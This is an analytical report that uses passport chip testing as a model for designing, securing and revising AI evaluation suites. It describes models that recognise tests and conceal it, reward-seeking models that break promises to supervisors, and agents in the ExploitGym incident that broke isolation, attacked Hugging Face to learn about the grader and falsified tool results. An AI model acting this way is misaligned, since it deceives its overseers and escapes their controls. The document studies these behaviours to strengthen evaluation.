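Faults in the tests added to the variation. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the tool the agent needed, so the tool failed. A simulated version of GitHub's search did not accept the syntax that the real one uses. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks ended in some execution failure. With 156 tasks and a single run in each language, three tasks could move a score by 2 points. Seah and colleagues therefore sensibly put more weight on patterns of behaviour than on exact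 figures.

The cybersecurity strand came closer to a controlled experiment, because the institutes started from the same settings and varied them one at a time. Doubling the limit on how much text an agent could process, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens, produced almost no extra successes. More randomness reduced one model's accuracy but hardly affected the other's, so a standard that set the same level for every model could put some of them at a disadvantage. The UK AI Security Institute also reports that the agents ran into faults in their virtual machines on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed. Those tasks could be solved in other ways, but the scores may still be too low.

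The institutes changed their method as they went along. After the February exercise, they added the second grading model, recorded more about the quality of each answer, and kept the graders' marks off the main annotation sheet so that the marks wouldn't influence the annotators. In July, France noticed that the graders had to work out which type of risk each task involved, although the test designers already knew, and tried a version without that question. Singapore and Korea have since followed up on one finding with a joint study of leaks in 12 routine office and web tasks, described in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026).

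### What the two series could detect

Several laboratories at a passport event can test the same sample, and many passport readers can try it. If one laboratory's result differs from the rest, someone can look for the reason, as happened at Ispra. In the Network's language tests, Singapore ran the models and the other institutes mostly graded the answers. This was an efficient way to meet the tests' aim of studying graders and translations. But an institute that only receives the answers cannot tell whether they were produced with a wrong setting, because every institute's copy would contain the same error.

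The Network's choice of common harnesses has a similar drawback. It makes results easier to compare by removing a source of disagreement, but it also prevents the Network from measuring how large that disagreement is. If Inspect had a fault that lowered every score by 5 points, institutes that all used Inspect would still agree with one another. The exercises could have detected such a fault only if they had included runs on each institute's own software.

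The passport events also had more known right answers. Doc 9303 determines the correct result for most of the chip tests, and the organisers in Sydney knew which passports were defective because they had made them. In the AI exercises, the graders were checked against human annotators' marks, although the annotators sometimes disagreed. The cybersecurity tasks are better because a program can check whether the agent reached the goal, but nobody knew in advance what score the model should get.

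Findings from passport events slowly fed into a written standard. They led to changes in ICAO's chip tests and exposed the gap that the planned requirements for readers should fill. Findings from the AI exercises mainly changed the next exercise. The Network's best-practice document contains little about agents, so it still has no clause to revise in response to findings such as the disagreement over agents that stop halfway. Somebody could now write a clause stating whether partial compliance with a malicious request counts as a failure.

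### Proficiency testing

Chemical and medical laboratories have a more formal way to compare themselves. In proficiency testing, an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories without telling them the answer and then scores each result. A common score is

z = (x − X) / σ,

where x is the laboratory's result, X is the assigned value and σ is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. By convention, a z between −2 and 2 is satisfactory. Beyond 3 in either direction, the laboratory has to find out what went wrong, and values in between are a warning. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard used for accrediting laboratories, expects them to compare their results with those of others where they can.

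The passport events only partly resemble this. Laboratories at Madrid and Ispra tested participants' own products, which had no assigned value, so a disagreement did not show which laboratory was right. The Network's exercises were meant to improve methods, not to score institutes.

A proficiency test for AI evaluators could use a frozen open-weight model. Suppose the organiser assigns it a score of 60 per cent on a set of items and sets σ at 3 points. An institute that reports 52 per cent has a z of −2.7 and gets a warning, while one that reports 50 per cent has a z of −3.3 and must investigate. Choosing the assigned value is the difficult part, as with any use of a frozen model. The organiser could take the median of all the participants' results, but if most of them share a faulty harness, an institute with the correct result will appear to be wrong.

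To get round this, each institute could run the model twice, first with its own procedure and then with a set-up that the organiser prescribes in full. Suppose ten institutes' scores spread over 12 points in the first run and 3 points in the second. Most of the disagreement would then come from choices that a standard could settle. If the spread stayed at 12 points, the institutes would have to look for errors in their own work or for something left unspecified in the instructions. The organiser could also use scripted stand-ins for the model to test the arithmetic, and transcripts with agreed marks to test the graders.

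Institutes would probably take more care with such a test than with their daily work. Medical organisers can reduce this problem by disguising a test sample as an ordinary patient's. An AI institute is likely to recognise a well-known frozen model, so the organiser would need several versions with small, undisclosed changes. It would then have to establish the right score for each version.

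## Keeping test items from the models they measure

ICAO publishes its tests down to the exact bytes. A manufacturer can look up the altered key in ISO7816_B_01, run the case itself and repair a fault before any state issues the passport. Engineers can safely consult the tests while building a chip, because the tests mostly check what Doc 9303 requires, and a chip that responds correctly in the laboratory will respond the same way at the border. The states' private keys must stay secret, but the tests do not contain them.

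Publishing the test items is a little riskier for passport readers than for chips, because a vendor could program a reader to reject the published faulty passports and accept everything else. Few people complain about a reader that accepts too much, like those in London that missed the wrong certificate, whereas travellers do complain about a chip that doesn't work.

With AI models, publishing the test items can invalidate the test. A score on 500 cybersecurity problems matters to a regulator only as evidence of how the model handles other problems, and it is poor evidence if the model has already learned those 500. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, or it may have learned in training to do whatever a grader rewards. Keeping the items secret helps prevent a model from learning them beforehand, but it helps much less with the other two problems.

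### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. The problems in SWE-bench Verified come from open-source projects that many developers use to train models. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem over 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of the problem text or the original fix for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details when given only a task's identification number. GPT-5 had access to the answers and might have revealed some in its prompts, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026.

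Rewritten test items are harder to find in training data than exact copies. For *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for problems that matched a test item in substance but not in wording. They found at least one for every item in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76 per cent of the items from CodeForces, a programming contest site. No standard filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of these duplicates.

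They then trained Olmo on half of MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as short stories. Its score rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half it had not seen. It did not improve on a related set of detective puzzles, though its score there was close to guessing. Scores on unseen items still rose by 10 to 11 points when rewritten items made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, the researchers' estimate of the natural rate.

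These results undermine an obvious check: publishing half of the items and comparing the model's scores on the two halves. On MuSR, the two scores would have agreed, but both would have been about 20 points too high. On MBPP, training on exact copies raised Olmo's score by 17 points on the half it had seen and by 9 on the other. With 250 items in each half and scores near 60 per cent, a gap of 8 points is less than two standard errors, so an evaluator could easily attribute it to chance.

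*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five kinds of contamination and argues that a private test set prevents only one, in which the model has learned the items themselves. The model may also have read the published case reports that the items are based on, or learned the outcome of an event it is supposed to predict. It may have seen so many problems of the same pattern that it no longer has to reason. An agent may also find the answers during the test, for example on the web. Because this depends on the run, the benchmark's author cannot rule it out in advance, and the evaluator has to check the logs.

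### Evaluation awareness

A model may recognise a test even if it has never seen the items. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites UK AI Security Institute results for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. An evaluator relying on such disclosures would have missed most cases. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to report any awareness that a model expresses, and warns that a model can be aware without mentioning it.

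It is less clear how much suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control simulated robots, examined hazardous tasks where the model's reasoning was visible. The reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in 19 per cent of single-turn episodes and 6 per cent of those where it controlled the robot step by step. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which accounted for most of these cases, acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference, a model that suspected a test one time in five would look 3 percentage points safer than it was, and one that always did would look 15 points safer. But more blatant hazards may both arouse suspicion and be easier to refuse. In one episode, the model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer in a test, then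 carried out the dangerous instruction anyway.

Other studies have found small effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites one in which only five of 25 models had a gap in compliance of more than 1 per cent, and another in which openly expressed awareness had a limited effect on behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims should specify which kind of awareness the evaluator measured. But according to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

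### Training that teaches a model to please its grader

During reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may learn the intended behaviour, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards. Ordinary tests cannot distinguish the two as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured reward-seeking by changing what the model believed. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. Each copy was then given a task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise.

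The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an early version were 40 and 24 per cent. Sensitivity to the grader also rose on average across 14 coding evaluations, though the increase was small or uncertain on some of them. Højmark and colleagues did not test the o3 that OpenAI released, so it may behave differently.

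Publishing the marking rules therefore carries a risk even if the items stay secret, because a model can learn from the rules what the grader rewards. A single published rubric probably poses much less risk than the experiment's thousands of documents written to create one belief.

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks agents to exploit known flaws in software, when some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a METR report, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to understand how the grader worked, rather than to steal answer keys. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary of the investigation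 that some agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks or for credentials. The investigators read the agents' reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, but had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

The agents had taken part of their idea of the grader from ExploitGym's public paper. They expected it to check how they had obtained each answer, though OpenAI apparently had not implemented that check. Many of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had been given unintentionally impossible tasks. Laboratories that use impossible tasks as reference samples should therefore isolate the agents especially well. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents also deliberately falsified tool results, all on a small scale. A test of the evaluation record should require that the agent cannot write to the log or reach the grader.

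### The emissions test that cars recognised

Vehicle regulators had a similar problem with software deliberately written to recognise a test. For decades they measured exhaust in a laboratory, with the car on rollers following a published schedule of speeds. The fixed schedule made results comparable between laboratories but also made the test easy to recognise. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that turned the emission controls fully on when it detected the test and reduced their effect in normal driving. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of violating the Clean Air Act and said the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

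Researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in two Volkswagen models, drove the cars on ordinary roads and measured between 5 and 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. The laboratories that ran the official test could have followed their procedure perfectly and still passed these cars.

The European Union has since added a road test to its laboratory test. Traffic, weather and hills vary between drives, so the car's software has no fixed schedule to detect, but the results are less precise. At first the EU allowed new diesel models to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. AI evaluators would face the same trade-off if they checked test results against samples of a model's real work, with users' permission. The evidence would be more realistic, but two laboratories would no longer be measuring the same thing.

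Volkswagen's engineers intended to deceive the regulator, but a model may learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the developer wanting it to. A ban on cheating would therefore not be enough, however well enforced.

### What secrecy costs

A standards body could publish the procedure and keep the items secret. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend this and cite two precedents. The SAT, the American university admissions test, has confidential questions but a documented design, and NIST tests face recognition software on images that vendors never see. AI items are harder to protect than SAT questions, because an evaluator who tests a hosted model has to send every item to the company that runs it.

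Secret items can reveal weaknesses that a developer's own report leaves out. NIST found that DeepSeek V4 did worse than its published results suggested on some benchmarks missing from the company's report, including PortBench, a secret set of software tasks. Contamination of the public benchmarks might explain this, but so might the company's choice of which benchmarks to report. NIST fixed its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have chosen them to fit the results. But keeping PortBench secret prevents DeepSeek from checking it for faulty tasks, which outsiders can do with a public benchmark.

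The holder of the test items could make secrecy easier to accept by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the items before the test and releasing the items after retiring them. Anyone could then confirm that nobody had swapped the items and check them for faults, though only after the results had been used.

A second approach is to generate fresh items from a public template. This suits arithmetic or simple programming, where software can compute the right answer, but not questions that need an expert to write and check them. Developers could generate practice items from the same template, and the MuSR result suggests that a model trained on them might improve on the test but on little else. Laboratories that draw their own items also need far more of them to show agreement than laboratories that share a set.

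Replacing test items over time limits how long a leaked item can distort results. MLCommons (2026), a non-profit consortium that runs AI benchmarks, is building a rotation system for AILuminate, which grades chat systems on their answers to prompts in twelve hazard categories. It plans to replace prompts when measurements show that they no longer distinguish well between models, rather than at fixed dates, and it keeps reserve sets for this. It plans to publish its methods but keep the prompts behind official results private. Rotation also requires people to write and check new prompts, and each additional writer could leak them.

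AILuminate also separates practice from the official test. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* gives the original split as 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones. AILuminate has four levels: a demonstration set, offline practice, online practice and the official test. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes offline practice as a way for developers to repeatedly adjust their systems to the benchmark. Online practice uses about half of the full prompt set and the same private grader as the official test, and developers may not publish the results under MLCommons' name. Practice helps developers find faults early, much as it helps passport manufacturers. But the model may also learn the style of the test or the preferences of its grader, so a good official score could exaggerate how safe the model is on other prompts.

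Thousands of harmful prompts would set off a provider's abuse detection, so MLCommons sends them through channels agreed with the provider. The provider therefore knows which traffic belongs to the test, and an unscrupulous one could serve a more cautious model on those channels. An evaluator could guard against this by sending a few of the less alarming prompts through an ordinary customer account and comparing the answers.

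The last option is to let a trusted body run the items, and technology may reduce how much trust this takes. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial that tested a Gemini Flash Lite model on confidential benchmarks inside a secure computing environment. The evaluators could not see the model's parameters, and Google could not see the prompts. The partners included MLCommons and the Singapore AI Safety Institute. However, the environment was part of Google Cloud, so a sceptical government would still have to trust the developer's technology. The arrangement also does not stop a model from recognising a test.

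Governments would also have to agree on which states may hold the test items. Every state can read ICAO's passport tests, including states with no passport industry. Secret items about cyberattacks or weapons can themselves be dangerous, and each additional holder makes a leak more likely. If each holder independently had a 3 per cent chance of leaking them in a year, an illustrative figure, ten holders would have a 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26 per cent, chance of at least one leak. A state without the items would have to accept foreign results without seeing the questions. Separate national sets would limit the damage from a leak but make results harder to compare.

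### Whether the evaluator's suite can be public

A suite that tests evaluators avoids much of this problem. An evaluator that reads SCORE_A_01, the invented test of consistent grading, and repairs its program so that identical answers get identical marks has made the improvement the test was meant to produce. The same is true of an evaluator that starts recording model versions because the suite requires it. Most of the tests with definite answers could therefore be public, as ICAO's are.

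The laboratory should still vary the details, because a grading program could otherwise pass SCORE_A_01 by recognising only the 20 unusual layouts in the published case. Tests of arithmetic are easy to vary. Suppose a stand-in can solve each of 100 items on zero to five of its five attempts. That gives 6¹⁰⁰ patterns, more than 10⁷⁷. The laboratory can draw one at random on the day and quickly compute the correct score, so the only practical way for an evaluator to prepare is to get the arithmetic right.

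Other reference samples would lose their value if they were public. An evaluator could learn the 14 behaviours in AuditBench and look only for those. A language model used as a grader could have been trained on published transcripts and their agreed marks, or might detect that it was being tested. The laboratory would have to keep these samples secret and replace them, but their content need not be dangerous. A model with a hidden tendency to flatter users is safe to share, so more states could hold this part of the suite than the questions about weapons.

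An evaluator might take more care than usual during a conformance test, as in proficiency testing, and scripted stand-ins are probably easy to recognise. The laboratory could inspect the evaluator's code, but the closest it could get to observing normal practice would be to pick some of the evaluator's ordinary evaluations at random, without notice, and check their logs against the same requirements.

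Before the test, an honest evaluator can run the public cases on its own equipment. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) provides a tool that measures how easily models can recognise a given evaluation, and it works with any evaluation built for the Inspect harness. The evaluator could also train an open model on some of its own items, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with Olmo, and test whether its contamination checks detect this. A laboratory could use such a model as a reference sample, since it would know exactly which items the model had been trained on.

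A certified evaluator would still need sound secret items for its actual work, and should report what it knows about contamination. Angulo and colleagues offer a form for this that allows "unknown" as an answer, which is often the only honest answer for a closed model. Basing a pass or fail on such a form would be premature. When two outside coders judged existing evaluation documents against related criteria, their median kappa was only 0.21, and they disagreed mostly about when a criterion applied.

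## Revising the tests when the standard changes

Leaks are one reason to replace test items. A suite also needs revision when its standard changes, when laboratories find mistakes in the tests, or, for AI, when models become too good for the tasks. Part 3 of ICAO's test standard, which covers passport chips, is a good case study because its release log goes back to the first draft. ICAO lists 23 releases, including drafts, between November 2005 and April 2023.

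### Twenty years of chip tests

The working group finished its first draft on 23 November 2005 and version 1.0 on 18 December 2006. ICAO presented working drafts of the test standard to its advisory group in March 2007 (ICAO, 2007). The working group then released nothing for six years. The sixth edition of Doc 9303 stayed in force throughout, so there was less to revise. But during those years researchers published both privacy attacks described earlier, on nationality and on individual passports, and neither appears in the log.

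The gap closed with PACE, the newer access method. Version 2.01, which included tests for PACE, dates from 28 February 2013, almost two years before the European Union began to require the method. Two more versions followed before the Madrid event in June 2014, and a third incorporated comments from that event. This schedule gave manufacturers time to repair chips that failed the tests and gave the test writers time to correct their mistakes.

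| Edition of Doc 9303 | Version of the chip tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth, 2006 | 1.0, December 2006 | Less than a year |
| Seventh, 2015 | 2.10, July 2016 | About a year |
| Eighth, 2021 | 3.00, April 2023 | About two years |
| Eighth, 2021 | 3.2, October 2025 | About four years |

The eighth edition appears twice because version 3.00 left out the new encoding for biometric data. That edition already supported the encoding, according to Biometric Update's *Veridos supports ICAO standard update for biometric verification of travel documents*. Version 3.2 brings the tests into line with the encoding, as ICAO's *Technical Advisory Group on the Traveller Identification Programme (TAG/TRIP) Fifth Meeting Report* (2025) explains. Part 3 grew from 232 pages in ICAO's version of October 2014 to 328 in version 3.00, so the test writers have more to maintain. Version 2.11, of March 2018, does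 not correspond to any edition. It added tests of Chip Authentication, a method for detecting clones, and made corrections that manufacturers and others had asked for.

A version may become available months after the date on its cover. Version 2.07 is dated October 2014, but ICAO posted it only in August 2015, according to Protocolbench's *Update of ICAO test specification* (2015). Nobody can cite a version officially until the advisory group endorses it, but laboratories often start using it earlier. At the London event in May 2016, they used a release candidate of version 2.10, two months before ICAO received the finished version, as Protocolbench reports. That version mainly added tests for PACE-CAM, the variant that caused trouble in London. Protocolbench's *Update of RF and Protocol Testing Part 3 V2.10 online* (2016) lists the changes. Working from drafts saves time, but it also makes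 it easier for two laboratories to end up using different versions, as happened in Madrid.

### Void tests and reused letters

When the working group deletes a test, it usually keeps the number and marks the entry void. In the unit on selecting files within a protected session, D_2 through D_5 are void. A reader who finds D_3 in an old test report can see that the test no longer exists and will not confuse it with a newer one.

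The group has, however, sometimes changed what a unit letter or part number means. Version 3.00 moved the Chip Authentication tests from unit T to unit I and then used the letter T for a new unit, so a failure in unit T means different things in reports from 2018 and 2023. Part 4 now covers how a reader processes a passport, but ICAO's *RF Protocol and Application Test Standard for e-Passport* (2007), also called Part 4, covered tests of the reader's radio interface.

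Even minor corrections can affect a verdict. Protocolbench describes the changes in version 2.07 as editorial, but they include corrected profiles for at least three tests, and a corrected profile can change which chips have to take a test. A chip that failed one of those tests under the old version might not have to take it under the new one, even though the test's steps are the same.

ICAO's reader tests of November 2025 list six items that version 3.0 does not cover, including the new encodings for fingerprints and iris images. The release log in the same document is less helpful because it has only one entry, for that version. Protocolbench mentions earlier ICAO tests for readers, but a vendor that passed those cannot learn from the log what has changed since. AI test writers should model their release logs on the full one in Part 3.

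### Six years to prepare, 54 days with the official tests

The new encoding for face images shows how a long preparation period can run out before the tests are ready. Groups from ISO and ICAO decided in January 2014 to develop the format, and ISO published the part on faces in December 2019, according to *New encoding of biometric data*, a page from RvIG, the Dutch government's identity data agency. Passport readers had to accept the format by 1 January 2026, after six years of preparation. Issuing states may use either format until 2030 and must then use the new one. Since many passports are valid for ten years, readers will need to handle the old format until about 2040.

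It is sensible to update the readers before issuers switch to the new format. A chip can support both the old and the new access method, but it cannot carry the face image in both encodings, so a reader that cannot decode the new one has no older version to use instead. If issuers had switched first, travellers would have arrived with photographs that no reader could display.

Much of the six years passed before there was a passport-specific profile to test against. The ISO standard allows many options that passports do not need, and ICAO's application profile narrows them down. For example, it requires a two-dimensional image and permits only three image formats. ICAO's list of publications dates the profile to August 2023, 28 months before the deadline. In February 2024, *Test Tools for the New Face Image Data Interchange Format in ePassports* (Henniger, 2024) was still discussing what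 test tools and data would be required. Many of the people who would need them had not heard of the change. Uwe Seidel, who chairs ICAO's working group on new technologies, asked 62 participants at a meeting of Frontex, the EU's border agency, and only 22 per cent knew of the new format and its effect on border control, according to Biometric Update's *New ICAO biometric passport standard adds flexibility*.

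Version 3.0 of the reader tests, the first to include cases for the new format, is dated 8 November 2025. That was the day after the trial in Montréal ended and 54 days before the deadline. ICAO's advisory group approved it the following week. A vendor that waited for the official tests would have had less than eight weeks to run them, fix its software and get the update to every border post.

Vendors that followed the work closely had more time. They had the sample files from the Sydney trial of October 2024, and Rajeshkumar promised draft test procedures for comment before the trial in Singapore. Germany's BSI planned a month of public review in April 2025 for a draft of its own biometric tests, which covered the transition, and scheduled the final version for 1 November. By February 2025, at least one company was selling reader software that supported the format, as Biometric Update's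 *Regula SDK update anticipates new ISO/IEC 39794-5 standard for biometric passports* reports. These drafts and trials probably explain much of the improvement between Sydney and Singapore, but only ten readers took part in Singapore, and their vendors were presumably among the better prepared.

The ninth edition of Doc 9303 is also behind the usual schedule. ICAO normally publishes a new edition every five years, so the ninth would have been due in 2026. Drafting began in February 2024, ICAO planned two full rounds of review for 2026, and the advisory group is due to give final approval in June 2027. In late November 2026, ICAO still listed the eighth edition as current, along with chip tests from October 2025, reader tests from November 2025 and certificate tests from August 2022. If the lags are similar to those in the table, tests that fully match the ninth edition will arrive between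 2028 and 2031.

### How quickly AI tasks wear out

A passport committee can tolerate such delays because a chip issued today will behave the same way in ten years. AI models change much faster. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) estimates that their time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. On METR's tasks, which are largely about software, it was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for public models.

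At that rate, the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and grows about tenfold in a year. ICAO's working group took 20 months to get from version 2.10 to version 2.11, a period in which the horizon would grow almost fiftyfold.

The same figures give a rough estimate of how long a set of tasks will last. Suppose the longest tasks in the set take a skilled person 160 hours, about a month of work, and the best model has a horizon of 27 hours. The model will complete half of even the longest tasks after

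3.6 × log₂(160 / 27) ≈ 9 months.

If the test writers double the length of the longest tasks, the set lasts only another 3.6 months, and a person needs twice as long to work through each of those tasks and confirm that it is solvable. If progress were half as fast, the original set would last 18 months, which is still shorter than either lag for the eighth edition of Doc 9303. Progress in other fields may be faster or slower than in software, so each set of tasks needs its own estimate.

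Scores on individual benchmarks have risen just as sharply. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

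Some benchmarks are nearly saturated when they are published. Kelly and colleagues (2026) found in *Humanity's First Exam* that the five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of its 544 questions correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86 per cent when a model had to be right over repeated tries and close variants of a question. A stricter scoring rule can therefore keep a set of items useful for longer, but the new scores are not comparable with the old ones, so the change needs a new version number, just as a change of items would.

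Near the top of the scale, a benchmark also stops distinguishing between models. Suppose one model answers 97 per cent of 500 items correctly and a better one makes half as many errors, scoring 98.5 per cent. The standard error of the difference is about 0.9 points, so the 1.5-point gap could easily be chance. A benchmark stops supporting a safety claim at lower scores than this. An evaluator who wants to show that a model cannot break into company networks needs tasks that the model fails. Once the model solves most of them, the result no longer supports the claim, however accurate the measurement is.

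### A slow suite and a fast one

Only some of the tests in an AI suite have to change as models improve. Tests that check whether a log includes the model version, or whether pass@5 is calculated correctly, do not depend on how capable the model is. The table sets out one possible schedule for revising the tests. Nobody has tried it, and the intervals are based on judgement.

| Part | What would force a change | Interval |
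|---|---|---|
| Record formats and reporting duties | New guidance from the International Network, or a regulator that needs more information | Two to three years |
| Exact tests of arithmetic and item lists | A mistake in a test | Corrections only |
| Grader checks | For the rules, very little; for the sample transcripts, new styles of answer | Rules every two to three years, transcripts every year |
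| Harness tests | New tools, or new ways of connecting to models | Each model generation |
| Tasks, and the prompts and tools used to get a model's best performance | Models that solve most of the tasks, leaks, better methods | About six months |

The first three rows make up most of a suite for testing evaluators, so that suite could follow a timetable like ICAO's. The tasks could be published separately, with their own version numbers, and an evaluator would not need a new certificate every time the tasks changed. ICAO has begun to do something similar with cryptography. Its advisory group endorsed a regularly updated paper on key lengths, separate from the editions of Doc 9303, so that states do not have to wait years for advice on which keys are still secure.

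Replacing the tasks at a fixed interval is not enough, since a single model release could make them obsolete. The maintainers of a safety suite could add a trigger based on scores, as MLCommons plans to do. For example, they could replace a set after six months or when the best model solves 80 per cent of it, whichever comes first. They would need to prepare the next set in advance.

### Rules for versions

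Every published result should identify the version of the suite, the task set, the harness and the grader. Without these details, "passed the grading tests" is as ambiguous as a failure in unit T. An unchanged agent's score differed by up to 12 points between Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 2.1. Maintainers should never reuse test numbers, and they should keep deleted tests in the list, marked void with a reason.

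If a laboratory later finds that a task was faulty, the evaluator can often correct the score from its logs. Suppose a model solved 50 of 89 tasks, or 56.2 per cent, and three tasks turn out to be impossible. If the model failed all three, the corrected score is 50 out of 86, or 58.1 per cent. If the grader passed it on all three, the corrected score is 47 out of 86, or 54.7 per cent. A change in the grader is almost as simple to handle, because the evaluator can use the new grader to mark the stored answers. New tasks or a new harness require a new run, which may be impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model. In that case the old result should stay under its old version number.

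Old and new versions also need to overlap. BSI brought version 6.0 of its guideline on biometrics into force on 1 November 2023, but some of its requirements became binding only 18 months later, on 1 May 2025. Systems due to go out of use before then could still get a certificate under the old version until around the end of 2024 (BSI publishes these dates with the guideline). BSI also keeps versions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4 of one test plan for identity cards on its website, and reserves version 1.4 for a single type of product. Phasing in requirements and keeping several versions available would both suit the slow part of an AI suite. For a new record format, the order should be the same as for face images, so regulators' software must be able to read the format before evaluators are required to write it.

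An 18-month overlap between old and new tasks would be far too long, because at METR's rate the time horizon would grow 32-fold. A month or two should be enough for evaluators to run both sets on the same few models. Publishing both scores is safer than using those runs to convert old scores into new ones, because a change of harness does not shift every model's score by the same amount, and a change of tasks could be just as uneven.

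Results should also have expiry dates, even for a model that has not changed. A finding that a model could not do something depends on how well the evaluator drew out its abilities, and somebody may later build a better harness. Six months might be a reasonable limit for such findings. A finding that the model could do something dangerous does not go out of date in the same way, as long as that version of the model and its safeguards remain in use. An evaluator's certificate could last two years, with a new test if the evaluator replaces its harness or grader.

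If the next set of tasks is late, as the reader tests nearly were, the old results may expire before there is a new test. If models already solve most of the old tasks, extending the old results would give a regulator false assurance, so it would be better for the maintainers to let them expire and announce that there is currently no valid test.

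## Choosing who maintains the tests

Somebody has to write each new set of tests, judge which reported faults are real and announce when old results expire. For passports, a United Nations agency, an international standards committee, a few national agencies and the manufacturers share this work. AI evaluation has candidates for each role, but they have not agreed on who should do what.

### How a passport test becomes official

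Until 1990, ICAO and ISO each published their own standard for machine-readable passports. According to Rajeshkumar, this ended because SC 17, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on identity cards, agreed in 1989 that ICAO would develop the specifications with help from ISO's experts and ISO would then endorse them as the international standard. SC 17 set up Working Group 3 (WG 3), which first met in Ottawa in early 1990.

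The tests follow a similar route. A task force of WG 3 writes them, ICAO's working group on new technologies approves them, and ICAO's advisory group endorses them for publication. States send representatives to the advisory group. WG 3's membership is more mixed because ISO's members, the national standards institutes, draw their experts from companies as well as public bodies.

The task force dates from September 2003. According to ICAO's *Report on Test Methodology Being Developed for MRTDs and e-MRTDs* (2007), it worked on the durability of passport books for a year before starting on radio links and protocols. The chip tests began as a German document, and Germany's experts brought version 1.02 of it to a three-day meeting in Paris in November 2005. In the release log in ICAO's chip tests, the task force's own first draft is dated the last day of that meeting.

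Something similar happened in 2013, when the suite needed tests for PACE, the newer access method. AFNOR, the French standards institute, and BSI, the German agency, had written a joint draft dated 13 January. The task force merged it into the suite within about a month and submitted the result to ICAO two weeks later. The work went this quickly because others had already done most of the drafting at their own expense.

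Companies mostly contribute corrections. The 2018 version of the chip tests addresses comments from the passport makers IDEMIA and Veridos. The latest reader tests include corrections that reader vendors, system integrators and laboratories asked for, according to ICAO's *Technical Advisory Group on the Traveller Identification Programme Fifth Meeting Report* (2025). At the same meeting, delegates called for more government resources, and both working groups said they use volunteers. WG 3 has started to give each editor a "shadow editor", who shares the work and can take over if the editor leaves (Rajeshkumar lists this among the group's plans for 2024).

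### What BSI kept and what it gave away

BSI still maintains its own guideline, TR-03105, alongside ICAO's documents. Tests that matter only to some countries or products can stay in that guideline, which covers, for example, identity cards, residence permits, and the procedure by which a reader proves it is authorized to access fingerprints.

Other tests have moved to ICAO. A Protocolbench post on version 1.5 of BSI's reader tests lists the 183 cases that moved in that revision. One of them, ISO7816_B_01, the case with the wrong authentication code, kept its number, but many others received new ones. BSI also transferred its tests of Chip Authentication to ICAO's chip tests. Because BSI moved these tests instead of copying them, manufacturers do not have to satisfy two diverging versions.

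A national agency can be slow. Protocolbench reports that BSI took more than a year to revise its chip tests together with those for identity cards, because members of a German industry forum commented on both and BSI wanted a text that everyone involved could accept. But BSI also certifies products, which gives it a reason to close loopholes. Its guideline now requires a laboratory to check, during certification, that the applicant's conformance statement matches the chip's actual features, so a manufacturer can no longer avoid a difficult test by leaving a feature off the form.

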